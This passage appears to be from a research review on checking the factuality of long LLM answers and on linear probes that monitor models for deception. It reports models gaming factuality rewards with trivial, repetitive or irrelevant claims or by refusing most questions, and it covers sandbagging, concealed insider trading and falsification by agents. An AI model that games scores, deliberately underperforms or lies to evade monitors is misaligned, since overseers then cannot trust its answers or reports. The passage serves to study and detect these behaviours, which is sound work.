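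Claimify was compared with three other methods on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o for all the extraction. The last column gives the share of claims whose verdict changed when the pipeline added full context and searched Google again.

| Method | Claims entailed by the text | Checkable content covered | Uncheckable content left out | Verdict changed by context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
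| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 11.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 11.9% |

Claimify has the best balance, but its developers also chose the criteria. GPT-4o did most of the judging, and a manual review of 80 sentences matched 97% of its coverage labels.

VeriScore can't flag errors in content it doesn't extract, and it extracted only 56% of the checkable content. In the EAVer comparison, its verifier caught about half of the unsupported claims in the human-labeled set. If both rates applied to the false statements in an answer, VeriScore would flag about 28% of them.

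A more recent audit found few serious problems. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, developed a pipeline for veterinary answers that gives more weight to claims that could harm an animal if they were wrong. They manually examined how a model had split 120 random segments, most of them about a sentence long, and found problems in 11, or 9%:

- In five segments, the meaning had shifted slightly.
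- In three, the model had not split the text completely.
- In two, a pronoun or similar reference remained unresolved.
- One produced an uninformative claim.

They found no invented claims and no omissions. To see how much the other problems affected the scores, they corrected the claims by hand and reran the pipeline. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores changed by an average of 0.07 for the affected segments and 0.006 across all 120 segments.

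The sample is small, so the true share of flawed segments could plausibly be between 5% and 16%. The rate may also be higher for other kinds of text. Kartáč and colleagues note that subjective and uncheckable claims are relatively rare in veterinary answers, and their splitter had access to the preceding text back to the last heading.

### When splitting helps the verifier

Splitting is meant to give the verifier easier questions. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tested whether this improves verdicts. They had verifiers judge each text whole, then split it into claims with different prompts and combined the claims' scores into one verdict.

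The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported texts labeled correctly and the share of unsupported texts labeled correctly. Guessing gives 50%. AlignScore and MiniCheck are small models trained to compare a text with evidence, and WiCE is another prompt for splitting a passage into claims.

| Text and verifier | Not split | VeriScore prompt | WiCE prompt | FActScore prompt |
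|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Claims from Wikipedia, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Splitting helped the weak verifier slightly on the Wikipedia claims but made the strong one worse. On the longer ChatGPT answers, a moderate split raised accuracy by about two points, while the finest split always lowered it.

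Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let *A*(whole) be the verifier's accuracy on the unsplit text and *A*(parts) its accuracy on the smaller claims. Let *e* be the chance that a single search returns misleading evidence, and *E* the combined chance of an error from splitting and from all the extra searches. Splitting helps if

*A*(parts) × (1 − *E*) > *A*(whole) × (1 − *e*).

Suppose *e* is 5% and *E* is 15%. If a weak verifier is right 60% of the time on whole texts and 80% on the parts, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 57% (0.60 × 0.95) to 68% (0.80 × 0.85). A strong verifier that is right 85% of the time on whole texts and 90% on the parts has less to gain, and its overall accuracy falls from 81% to 77%. Hu and colleagues did not measure *e* or *E*, so the formula explains the pattern but can't be used to predict when to split.

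They tested the explanation by changing the length of the texts. When they shortened the ChatGPT answers to single claims, splitting no longer improved MiniCheck's balanced accuracy. When they put the preceding sentences in front of each Wikipedia claim, splitting no longer lowered accuracy, but it raised it by at most one point, and every score was below 57%. The second test is weak because they kept each claim's original label without checking whether the added sentences were supported.

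A third test used texts built to be one to nine sentences long, each split into a fixed number of claims. Results were best when there were no more claims than sentences. FActScore is designed to split text much more finely, into several claims per sentence.

Some of the damage comes from bad splits rather than from splitting itself. Hu and colleagues examined texts that a verifier had judged correctly when whole but incorrectly after splitting, and found missing context, vague references, needless fragments and changed meanings. FActScore's prompt tended to produce too many fragments, and VeriScore's tended to leave out context. When a model reviewed and corrected the splits from FActScore's prompt, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, just above its score without splitting. The same review raised balanced accuracy with VeriScore's prompt by only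 one point.

Tang and colleagues gave the verifier the right document, so it didn't have to search for evidence. Splitting sentences into atomic facts raised GPT-4's average balanced accuracy by 0.3 points, to 75.6%, and lowered that of their best MiniCheck model by 1.4 points, to 73.3%. It also multiplied the time and cost by two to four. They advise against splitting at the checking stage unless it clearly improves accuracy. A pipeline may still need small claims to find the evidence.

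These tests measure only whether the verdict on a whole text is right. They don't measure whether a method shows which part is wrong, though finding that part is often the reason for splitting a long answer.

A fixed template can do more damage than a flexible split. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had small open models divide each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and look for evidence on each part. On short claims from the FEVER dataset, this reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 88.7% to 61.1%. When the model also checked the evidence against the full claim before giving a verdict, its accuracy rose to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset where the template had reduced accuracy, this extra step recovered 53% of the loss.

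### Splitting only the complicated sentences

If splitting helps with complicated sentences but hurts with simple ones, a pipeline could treat the two differently. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sentence as the basic unit and uses each sentence's structure to decide how to check it.

A model lists the entities in the sentence and links each pair that the sentence connects by a checkable fact. If all the entities are connected and no two are more than three links apart, the verifier judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, it judges each linked pair separately but is still given the full sentence. If it refutes any pair, the sentence counts as false. If some pairs remain undetermined, the pipeline turns them into new claims and searches again.

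In the sentence about Alder, the links might run from 1931 to the degree, then to Alder, the bridge, and the following year. That would put the two dates four links apart, so the verifier would judge the pairs instead of the whole sentence. A sentence that mentioned only the degree and its date would not be split.

Using GPT-4o-mini, Wang and colleagues compared ElementCheck with VeriScore and another pipeline, FastFact, on 2,468 sentences that all three had covered. ElementCheck was no better than VeriScore at separating supported sentences from the rest, with a balanced accuracy of 73.8% against 74.4%. FastFact reached 65.1%. ElementCheck did better when the methods also had to tell refuted sentences from undetermined ones, reaching 57.1%, compared with 51.8% for VeriScore and 48.0% for FastFact. It made about 26 model calls and 21 searches per answer, compared with 45 and 34 for VeriScore.

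Most of the benefit seems to come from the second search. In a version that checked every sentence by its pairs, adding the second search raised the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16% to 52%. Adding the rule that keeps simple sentences whole raised that share to 56% and cut the share of sentences needing a second check from 59% to 21%.

The rule for choosing which sentences get the pairwise check matters less. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues sent the same share of sentences to that check but varied how they chose them. Choosing by links gave a balanced accuracy of 66.1%, compared with 65.1% to 65.7% when choosing by sentence length, by number of entities or at random. Adapting the unit saves work, but there is little evidence that choosing sentences by their links makes the verdicts more accurate.

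### True statements in a misleading order

Even perfect extraction and verification would miss some falsehoods, because they arise from how the claims fit together. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of texts with such falsehoods. In one example, a man was violent, the couple broke up, and the woman then went out with someone else. If the retelling puts the outing first, it seems to have provoked the violence.

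The texts were made from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini broke each summary into events in chronological order, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new summary one event at a time, with instructions to treat each event as happening after the ones before it. The amount of shuffling is the share of event pairs in the wrong order. The easiest texts have 80% to 90% of their pairs reversed, and the hardest have 5% to 15%. A text with *n* events has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so with ten events, the hardest texts have only three to six of their 45 pairs reversed.

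Human annotators checked 200 of the new summaries. At every level of difficulty, they found that at least 96% changed the meaning of the original and at least 98% kept its events intact.

The table shows how well each method ranks the correct summaries above the shuffled ones. Every method was given the original book text or episode transcript, so search errors could not affect the results.

| Method | What it checks | AUROC, easiest | AUROC, hardest | AUROC, average |
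|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | Atomic claims | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | Claims and their order | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected for a method that judges each claim alone. Reading the whole text helped only a little. The test did not include the strongest models of its time, and current models may do considerably better.

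DoveScore is the repair that Zheng, Lapata and Pan propose. It separates claims about events from descriptive claims, whose order doesn't matter, and checks them all. It then sorts the correct events twice, once by their order in the source and once by their order in the summary, and measures how far the two orders agree. If α is the share of claims that describe events, the score is

α × *S*(events) × *S*(order) + (1 − α) × *S*(descriptions),

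where *S*(events) and *S*(descriptions) are the shares of correct claims of each kind, and *S*(order) is the share of event pairs in the right order.

DoveScore raised the average AUROC from 0.50 to 0.65, barely above the 0.64 the same model reached by reading the whole text. On the hardest texts, DoveScore did slightly worse than whole-text reading.

Small changes of order are hard to catch. Version C of Alder's biography mentions the missing money just before her departure, although she left first. Suppose 12 of its 20 claims describe events, which makes 66 pairs of events, and only this pair is reversed. Even if DoveScore sorts every event correctly, *S*(order) is 65/66 and the final score is 0.99. A biography with one wrong date would score lower, at about 0.95, although the error might be harmless.

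Both events happened in 1952, so the sorter can detect the reversal only if its source gives the months. Restoring the order might not be enough, because the biography also leaves out that she went to teach. DoveScore can't detect that omission because it checks only what the text includes.

Version C may also be subtler than some MontageLie texts because it doesn't state which event came first. A writer told that one event follows another may add a word such as "afterward", which turns the false order into an explicit false claim. Verification could catch that claim if the splitter kept the word.

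### Two people with one name

True claims about different people can also combine into a false biography. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia. For each name, they gave language models five retrieved passages, often about more than one of these people, and asked for a biography.

In a biography of Dick Hanley, Llama 2 13B wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer, and the death date belongs to a different Dick Hanley, known for American football. The biography still gets a FActScore of 100% because Wikipedia supports each fact about one of the two men.

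Their fix, D-FActScore, groups facts that a reader would take to be about the same person, then checks every fact in a group against only the Wikipedia page that best matches the group. In the Hanley biography, facts about one of the two men would then fail.

Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models. ChatGPT's score fell from 98.3% to 92.1%, and Tulu's, another open model, fell from 91.9% to 83.2%. Llama's fell from 94.8% to 78.4%, which put it below Tulu. Llama had copied more sentences accurately from the passages but was worse at distinguishing between the people.

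An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order but missed part of the problem. It lowered Llama's score by 8.9 points, while the annotators had lowered it by 16.4. All three models are from 2023, and Chiang and Lee chose the names to cause confusion, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how large it would be in ordinary answers from current models.

D-FActScore would not help with version C, because all 20 claims are about Alder and her own page would support them. It would help if the biography had included a dismissal for theft that happened to another Ruth Alder. Better decontextualization could catch that error too, because "Ruth Alder, the bridge engineer, was dismissed for theft" is false as a single claim. It would not help with version C, where every claim stays true however much correct context is added.

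A false connection can also be explicit. Chiang and Lee's example is a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't cause the first. D-FActScore doesn't address such sentences. If the splitter kept the causal link in a claim, the verifier could at least reject that claim.

Mixed evidence can mislead a verifier even when the verifier checks only one claim. Dey and Collomosse describe "patchwork" support, in which one document confirms the person and another confirms the date, but the documents don't describe the same event. To detect this and similar problems, they measured how often the evidence cited for a "supported" verdict entails the full claim. On one dataset with several documents per claim, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right verdict 67.4% of the time, but the cited evidence entailed the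 full claim for only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts.

Their repair compares the full claim with three-sentence passages and can withdraw a "supported" verdict if none of them supports the claim strongly enough. Adding it to the step that checks evidence against the full claim increased the share of verdicts with adequate evidence in 10 of 12 tests and accuracy in 9. But the repair checks one claim at a time, so it would not detect the suggestion of theft in version C.

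### Whether a probe could do better

Neither MontageLie nor *Merging Facts* tests probes, so we don't know from them whether a probe would catch what text-based methods miss. It might, because the activations at the sentence about Alder's departure could carry the suggestion created by the missing money.

A probe would still need training examples that label such a suggestion as a falsehood. The probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues do not target statements that are true but misleading, so a low score on version C is correct for them, even if the model arranged the sentences to deceive.

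## How far the true and false labels can be trusted

The labels used to train probes to recognize factual errors usually come from checking answers against web searches. Obeso and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 pick out the entities in long answers (names, dates, citations and other specific details), search the web for each one, and label it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The probes learned to treat both of the last two labels as hallucinations, so a true date that the search failed to confirm becomes a training example of a hallucination.

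Labels from automatic checkers also serve as the answer key in tests, including those of VeriFastScore and the resampling methods. A checker's mistakes can therefore affect what a probe learns and how accurate every method appears.

### Two people check 300 verdicts

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested five published ways of training models to be more factual, using VeriScore to score the long answers. To check VeriScore, two of the researchers independently labeled the same 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. For each claim, they read up to ten search results and chose "supported", "not supported" or "cannot tell". They counted the last two as unsupported, as VeriScore does.

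The two annotators gave the same label to 78% of the claims they both labeled. On those 203 claims, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted, but only 65% of the ones it rejected.

When comparing models, this mostly makes the scores too low. It matters more for a monitor, because each rejection raises an alarm. About a third of the alarms were for claims that the search results did support. The rest were for unsupported claims, which weren't necessarily false.

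The biographies written by the untrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, contained 27.6 claims on average, of which VeriScore rejected 15.6. If the audit's error rates held for these biographies, about 5.5 of those rejections would be wrong, and 62% of the claims would be supported instead of 43%.

The 65% is based on about 80 rejected claims, judging from the published percentages, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 54% and 75%. The 65% also leaves out every claim the annotators disagreed on, and these were probably the harder ones.

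The annotators in the audit looked nothing up themselves, so they could tell when VeriScore had misread the search results, but not when the results were misleading or left out evidence that mattered. This may explain why the audit produced a figure of 97% even though VeriScore accepted about half of the unsupported claims in the human-labeled set used in the EAVer comparison.

Rejections were even less reliable on harder material. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested VeriScore on research reports written by AI systems, where the evidence for a sentence is often spread over a whole paper. VeriScore accepted only 37% of the supported claims, because it tended to label a claim "unsupported" when its search found nothing useful. The paper's figures imply that slightly fewer than half of its rejections were right.

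### Changing the evidence or the question

A verdict also depends on which source the checker uses. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the untrained model's average share of supported claims fell from 35% to 14%. Changing the source affected the scores more than any of the training methods did. Two of those methods scored slightly below the untrained model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia.

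Amatya and colleagues also tried a relevance filter, in which a language model removes claims that don't address the prompt. This lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general factual questions. Like VeriScore, the filter often removes claims that it should keep. The annotators confirmed 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so the true effect of irrelevant claims is probably smaller than these drops.

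The wording of the labeling instructions can matter just as much. Many benchmarks pair each question with a short reference answer and label a model's answer by comparing the two. If the model's answer adds a true detail that the reference leaves out, a labeler told to look for support in the reference will call the answer a hallucination. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 900 answers that a person had labeled for factual correctness.

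When asked whether the reference supported an answer, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers from one small model, Mistral 7B, and missed none of its errors. When asked to look only for contradictions and false details, it wrongly flagged 40 correct answers and missed 17 errors. Claude Opus 4.7's wrong flags barely changed between the two prompts, from 28 to 24. Using a more capable labeler therefore doesn't guarantee that the labels mean what the researchers intended.

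Labelers can also rely on memory instead of the source text. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, had GPT-4o-mini rate how well summaries matched a source document. When the source agreed with common knowledge, the model preferred an unsupported summary to a supported one in 0.2% of cases. When the source contradicted common knowledge and the unsupported summary was true, the rate rose to 3.1%.

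### Checks on the labels behind a probe

Obeso and colleagues checked Claude's labels in several ways. In one check, a person who hadn't seen the labels searched the web for 50 randomly chosen entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so few entities, the true rate of agreement could be between about 71% and 92%. This check also can't reveal errors that Claude never picked out.

To test Claude's labels, researchers had a model rephrase passages from Wikipedia and plant 904 errors in 100 of them, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotes. Claude found 729 of the errors (80.6%). It missed the other 175 because it didn't pick them out to check, and it correctly labeled every planted error it did pick out. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities it checked. Facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up, so Claude's labels may be less accurate on real answers.

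Entities that Claude wrongly flagged as false count fully in both training and testing, while errors it missed count for less. The researchers score a probe only on the entities Claude picked out, so missed errors don't enter the test. In training, they count as ordinary correct text, but with much less weight than the labeled entities.

Suppose Claude picks out 100 entities, of which 20 are false. At the rates above, it flags all 20 and about 13 of the 80 true ones. So 13 of its 33 hallucination labels (39%) are wrong, although it mislabels only 13% of all the entities.

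Relabeling the test answers with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, raised the AUROC of two probes by only about 0.01. But both labeling models came from the same company and checked facts by searching the web, so they may make many of the same mistakes.

### Experts miss errors too

Huang and colleagues found that even specialists label research reports poorly when they work alone. They recruited researchers with PhD-level expertise, who proposed questions in their own fields. AI systems wrote reports on those questions, and the researchers chose the reports they felt most confident about. Among the claims to be labeled, Huang and colleagues hid 143 with known answers. The experts knew about these hidden tests and had to pass them to be paid in full.

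The experts were right about only 60.8% of the hidden claims. 120 of these contained planted errors, so an expert who rejected every claim would have been right 84% of the time. The experts must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors.

The experts did much better as reviewers. In later rounds, an AI agent checked the same claims. Wherever it disagreed with the current label, an expert compared its evidence with the existing reasons and decided whether to change the label. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after one round and 90.9% after three, as the agents improved. In the first review round, the experts corrected 22.4% of the labels after seeing a correct verdict from the agent, and a wrong verdict misled them on 2.8%.

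This procedure has a drawback when the labels are used for testing. DeepFact-Eval, the agent used in the last two rounds, also has the highest score on the finished benchmark. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revisions can tune the labels to an agent's style of reasoning, and they plan new expert reviews to correct for this.

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) also used a model to find errors that human annotators had missed. After people had annotated a set of texts, a language model suggested further errors for them to review, which raised the number of confirmed errors from 1,627 to 2,131.

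### How wrong labels distort a test

Wrong labels can make a detector look worse or better than it is, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes as the labeler. If the label errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, they pull its measured AUROC toward 0.5. Let *A* be the detector's real AUROC, *a* the share of items labeled false that really are false, and *b* the share of items labeled true that are really false. Then

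measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*a* − *b*) × (*A* − 0.5).

In the example with 100 entities, *a* is 20/33 and *b* is zero. A perfect detector, with *A* = 1, would have a measured AUROC of only about 0.80, because it would rank the 13 mislabeled entities no higher than the other true ones. A detector that copied the labeler and gave the same high score to all 33 flagged entities would have a real AUROC of about 0.92, but its measured AUROC would be 1.0, higher than the perfect detector's.

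A probe could plausibly share mistakes of this kind. Searches often fail to confirm obscure details, and a model may be unsure of those details even when it gets them right. A probe that responded to this uncertainty would agree with the wrong labels as well as the right ones. The best probes of Obeso and colleagues score about 0.90 on long answers, above the 0.80 in the example. Their labels may be more accurate than the example assumes, more of the entities may be false, or the probes may have learned some of the labeler's mistakes. The published checks are too small to distinguish between these explanations.

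*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of distortion. In its benchmark, TRIVIA+, models answer questions using a supplied document, and several people label each sentence of the answers. The researchers scored the same detectors against these human labels, a copy with 15% of the labels flipped at random, and labels written by a language model. The table gives F1 scores for detecting hallucinated answers.

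| Detector | Human labels | 15% flipped at random | Labels from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.675 | 0.611 | 0.763 |
| Language model as judge, shown three examples | 0.692 | 0.613 | 0.929 |
| Mistral 7B fine-tuned on human labels | 0.663 | 0.620 | 0.708 |

The three detectors score within 0.03 of each other on the human labels. On the labels from a language model, the judge scores far higher than the other two, but those labels matched the human labels only 74.9% of the time. The labeler was also a language model prompted as a judge, so the judge in the table mostly made the same mistakes as the labeler.

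Wrong training labels did less harm. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on noisy labels and tested it on the human labels, its F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports that ambiguous and wrong labels can substantially change how fact-checking models rank. When Huang and colleagues reviewed the cases where DeepFact-Eval disagreed with two older benchmarks, its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on one and from 82.0% to 93.0% on the other. These corrected figures are probably too high. Reviewing only disagreements can raise the score but not lower it, because it misses cases where DeepFact-Eval and the label are both wrong.

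### When the score becomes a target

A score that works reasonably well on ordinary answers can fail once developers train models to raise it. A model can easily raise its share of supported claims by repeating safe statements or adding trivial ones. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could score 100% by saying ten times that he is a human.

Mistral 7B had a FActScore of 54.0% for ordinary biographies, but 83.0% when fine-tuned to write uninformative ones and 78.0% when fine-tuned to write repetitive ones. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% when fine-tuned to write uninformative biographies, far above Mistral's score for ordinary ones.

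Their remedy, Core, filters the claims before the verifier sees them. It gives each claim *c* the weight

*w*(*c*) = −log *P*(*c* | trivial facts),

where the trivial facts are statements true of anyone with a biography, such as "this person exists". A claim that follows from them gets a weight near zero. Core then selects the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim entails another, so a paraphrase can't count twice. With Core, the scores of Mistral's uninformative and repetitive biographies fell to 36.2% and 21.9%, while its ordinary biographies still scored 49.6%.

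Metrics that compare a summary with its source have a similar weakness. Ramprasad and Wallace added sentences with no content to summaries, which raised the scores on several of these metrics, often by more than switching to a more factual model would have. Their GPT-4o-mini judge was hardly affected.

One of the training methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, FactGRPO, uses VeriScore's verdicts directly as a reward. If an answer contains *T* claims and *S* of them are supported, the main part of the reward is

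*S* / (1 + *T*).

Relevance to the question can add at most 0.1 to the reward. When a model trained with this reward was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it said it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. This answer received 0.93 out of a possible 1 on the main part of the reward.

Under this reward, 36% of the biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the model exploits a flaw in the reward. The reward clearly has the flaw, but the 36% doesn't show that training made the model exploit it. The share ranged from 36% to 46% across the models that wrote long answers, so FactGRPO was at the low end. Their training run was also only about a tenth as long as the original, and the reward hardly rose during it. The relevance filter that identified these claims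 often removed relevant ones by mistake, so the real shares may be lower.

Refusing to answer can raise a score even more. KnowRL, another of the five methods, reports accuracy only on the questions a model attempts. On 500 short factual questions, the published KnowRL model raised this accuracy from 2.0% to 5.7% by declining 93% of the questions. Its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

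## Probes that give one score to a whole passage

Researchers can train a probe for lies without labels from a fact-checker by instructing a model to be honest in one text and deceptive in another, then training the probe to distinguish the two. The standard version of this design comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025), which used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

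### Training on honest and deceptive copies of a sentence

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) repeated the five-step training on a smaller Llama model, using 306 true statements.

1. Write a pair of conversations. In both, a user asks for a fact and the assistant replies with the same true statement. Only the system prompt differs. These are the instructions placed before the conversation, and they call the assistant honest in one copy and deceptive in the other.
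2. Cut the last five words of the statement, leaving for instance "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The sentence could now end truthfully or falsely.
3. Run both copies through the model and save the activations at one layer for each remaining token of the statement. The tokens of the system prompt stay out, because they contain the label.
4. Fit a logistic regression that separates the deceptive copies from the honest ones.
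5. To score a new answer, apply the probe to every token and average the results.

In step 4, the probe gives each training example a probability *p* of being deceptive. The example adds −ln *p* to the total loss if it is deceptive and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is honest. A deceptive example with a *p* of 0.9 adds 0.11, while one with a *p* of 0.2 adds 1.61. The fitting procedure adjusts the weights to minimize the sum of the total loss and a penalty on large weights. The penalty makes the probe less likely to memorize quirks of a few hundred sentences.

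The assistant's words are the same in both copies, so the probe can't use them to tell the copies apart. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reasoned that the remaining difference should reflect an intention to finish the sentence deceptively. It could also come from having just read the word "deceptive", so the probe has to be tested on conversations unlike those it was trained on.

They therefore tested it on several other kinds of deception:

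- Insider trading, where the model conceals that it has traded on inside information.
- Sandbagging, where the model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation.
- Roleplaying, with 371 scenarios that give a character a reason to lie, each followed by an honest answer and a deceptive one.
- AI Liar, with 27 scenarios in two versions each. The question and answer are the same word for word, and only the background information makes one of them deceptive.

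*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets such as sandbagging and insider trading. But the probe also falsely flagged completely honest responses, and later work found that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play.

### The training prompt matters most

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B to find which choices in this recipe affect the result. They varied the pair of system prompts, the statements, the layer and the tokens used. The system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

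These shares depend on the range of options compared. The prompts differed widely in wording and purpose, while the Gemma experiment covered only three layers. The result still means that two probes with the same architecture and training sentences can behave very differently because of one line of instructions.

The researchers then wrote pairs of prompts for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. The pair for lying under pressure contrasts an instruction to state inconvenient truths with an instruction to give the more convenient answer even if it is inaccurate. The table compares the default prompt with the best of these prompts for each test set. MASK is the benchmark by Ren and colleagues that puts models under pressure to lie.

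| Test set | AUROC, default prompt | AUROC, best matched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten test sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The default probe performed close to chance on sandbagging, where the original probe had done very well. The models differ greatly in size, so the results don't contradict each other. But a good AUROC on one model doesn't guarantee a good one on another.

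The scores in the right-hand column are inflated because the researchers picked the best prompt for each test set after seeing the results. A single probe chosen in advance for all ten sets averaged only 0.721. To check how much of the gain was luck, they split each test set in half and picked the best of the 16 probes on one half. That probe also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with the 6% expected by chance.

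They also generated a new test set for each type of deception, so they knew the type beforehand. The probe matched to each type ranked in the top three on that type's test set in 8 of 16 cases, compared with three expected by chance, and beat the default probe in 12. Matching the probe to the type of deception therefore helps, though not reliably, and it requires a monitor to know which type to expect.

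In one of their examples, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson has to say whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The default probe wrongly flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on prompts about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suspect the default probe reacts when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for lying.

### Instructed lies are easier to catch

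A probe trained on instructions to deceive may work best on instructed lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested lie detectors on DolusChat, a set of conversations in which an assistant holds sensitive information and may mislead someone about it. The AUROC was 0.94 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.98 for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures combine lies the model told because of an added instruction with lies it told without one. When the researchers separated the two, the detector recognized the instructed lies almost perfectly but could barely tell the spontaneous ones from truthful answers.

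*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, reports that its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 but much lower recall. The probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification at a threshold that flags 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that flags 1%.

That probe had no access to the activations of Gemini, the Google model that did the deceiving. The researchers replayed Gemini's transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, whose activations they could read. A probe can therefore reach a high AUROC just by detecting signs of deception in the text. Only tests where the text contains no such signs can show that a probe detects what the speaking model itself represents as true.

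### A broader dataset

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to overcome the narrow training with a much larger and more varied dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings). It has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including trivia questions, medical exams, negotiations, social deduction games and reports on the output of software tools. Exactly half of the transcripts end in a knowing falsehood, a statement the model believes to be false.

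They built about three quarters of the transcripts by adding a follow-up question to an existing conversation. The label on each transcript describes only the final reply. In one, the assistant has said that the fastest animal is the sloth, and the user asks whether everything it said was correct. The assistant admits the error, so the transcript counts as honest. In another, the assistant has correctly said that Mars is named after the Roman god of war, then wrongly changes this to the Greek god of agriculture, so the transcript counts as a falsehood.

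This design makes it harder for the probe to rely on wording. About 39,000 of the final replies are stock phrases such as "Yes, I was being straight with you", which are false after a lie and true after an honest answer. The researchers also balanced the honest and false transcripts for length and number of messages.

All the falsehoods either depend on context or concern facts that any competent model should know, so the same labels work for every model. The drawback is that the model under study usually reads a lie that another model wrote. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 wrote 47% of the final replies, and models produced most of the lies under a hidden instruction that the researchers then deleted from the transcript.

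A transcript entered the dataset only if four small language models agreed with its label. The researchers then had Claude Fable 5 judge random samples and estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong. Labels based on web searches have far higher error rates, partly because the evidence for the transcript labels is usually in the transcript. But Claude and the four filtering models worked from largely the same written rules, so the figure measures agreement under those rules and would not include any errors the rules cause.

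### Asking whether the answer was truthful

To score an answer, Hollinsworth and colleagues append the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and write the model's reply for it. They do this twice, once with "Yes." and once with "No.", and apply the probe to both versions. The final score is the difference,

contrast = *s*("Yes.") − *s*("No."),

where *s* is the probe's score. If the model knows that its answer contained a falsehood, "Yes." is a lie and "No." is honest, so the contrast should be high. If the answer was honest, it is the other way round.

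Subtracting one score from the other removes anything that affects both equally. Suppose "Yes." would score 2 and "No." would score −4, a contrast of 6. If the conversation is about fraud and this raises every score by 3, the scores become 5 and −1, and the contrast is still 6.

The contrast still needs a threshold, because zero doesn't necessarily separate lies from honest answers. In one published pair from the exam experiment, where a hint pointed the model to an answer it had not chosen before, the honest answer has a contrast of −14.81 and the deceptive one has a contrast of −0.48. Both are negative, but the deceptive answer scores higher than all 197 honest answers from the same model.

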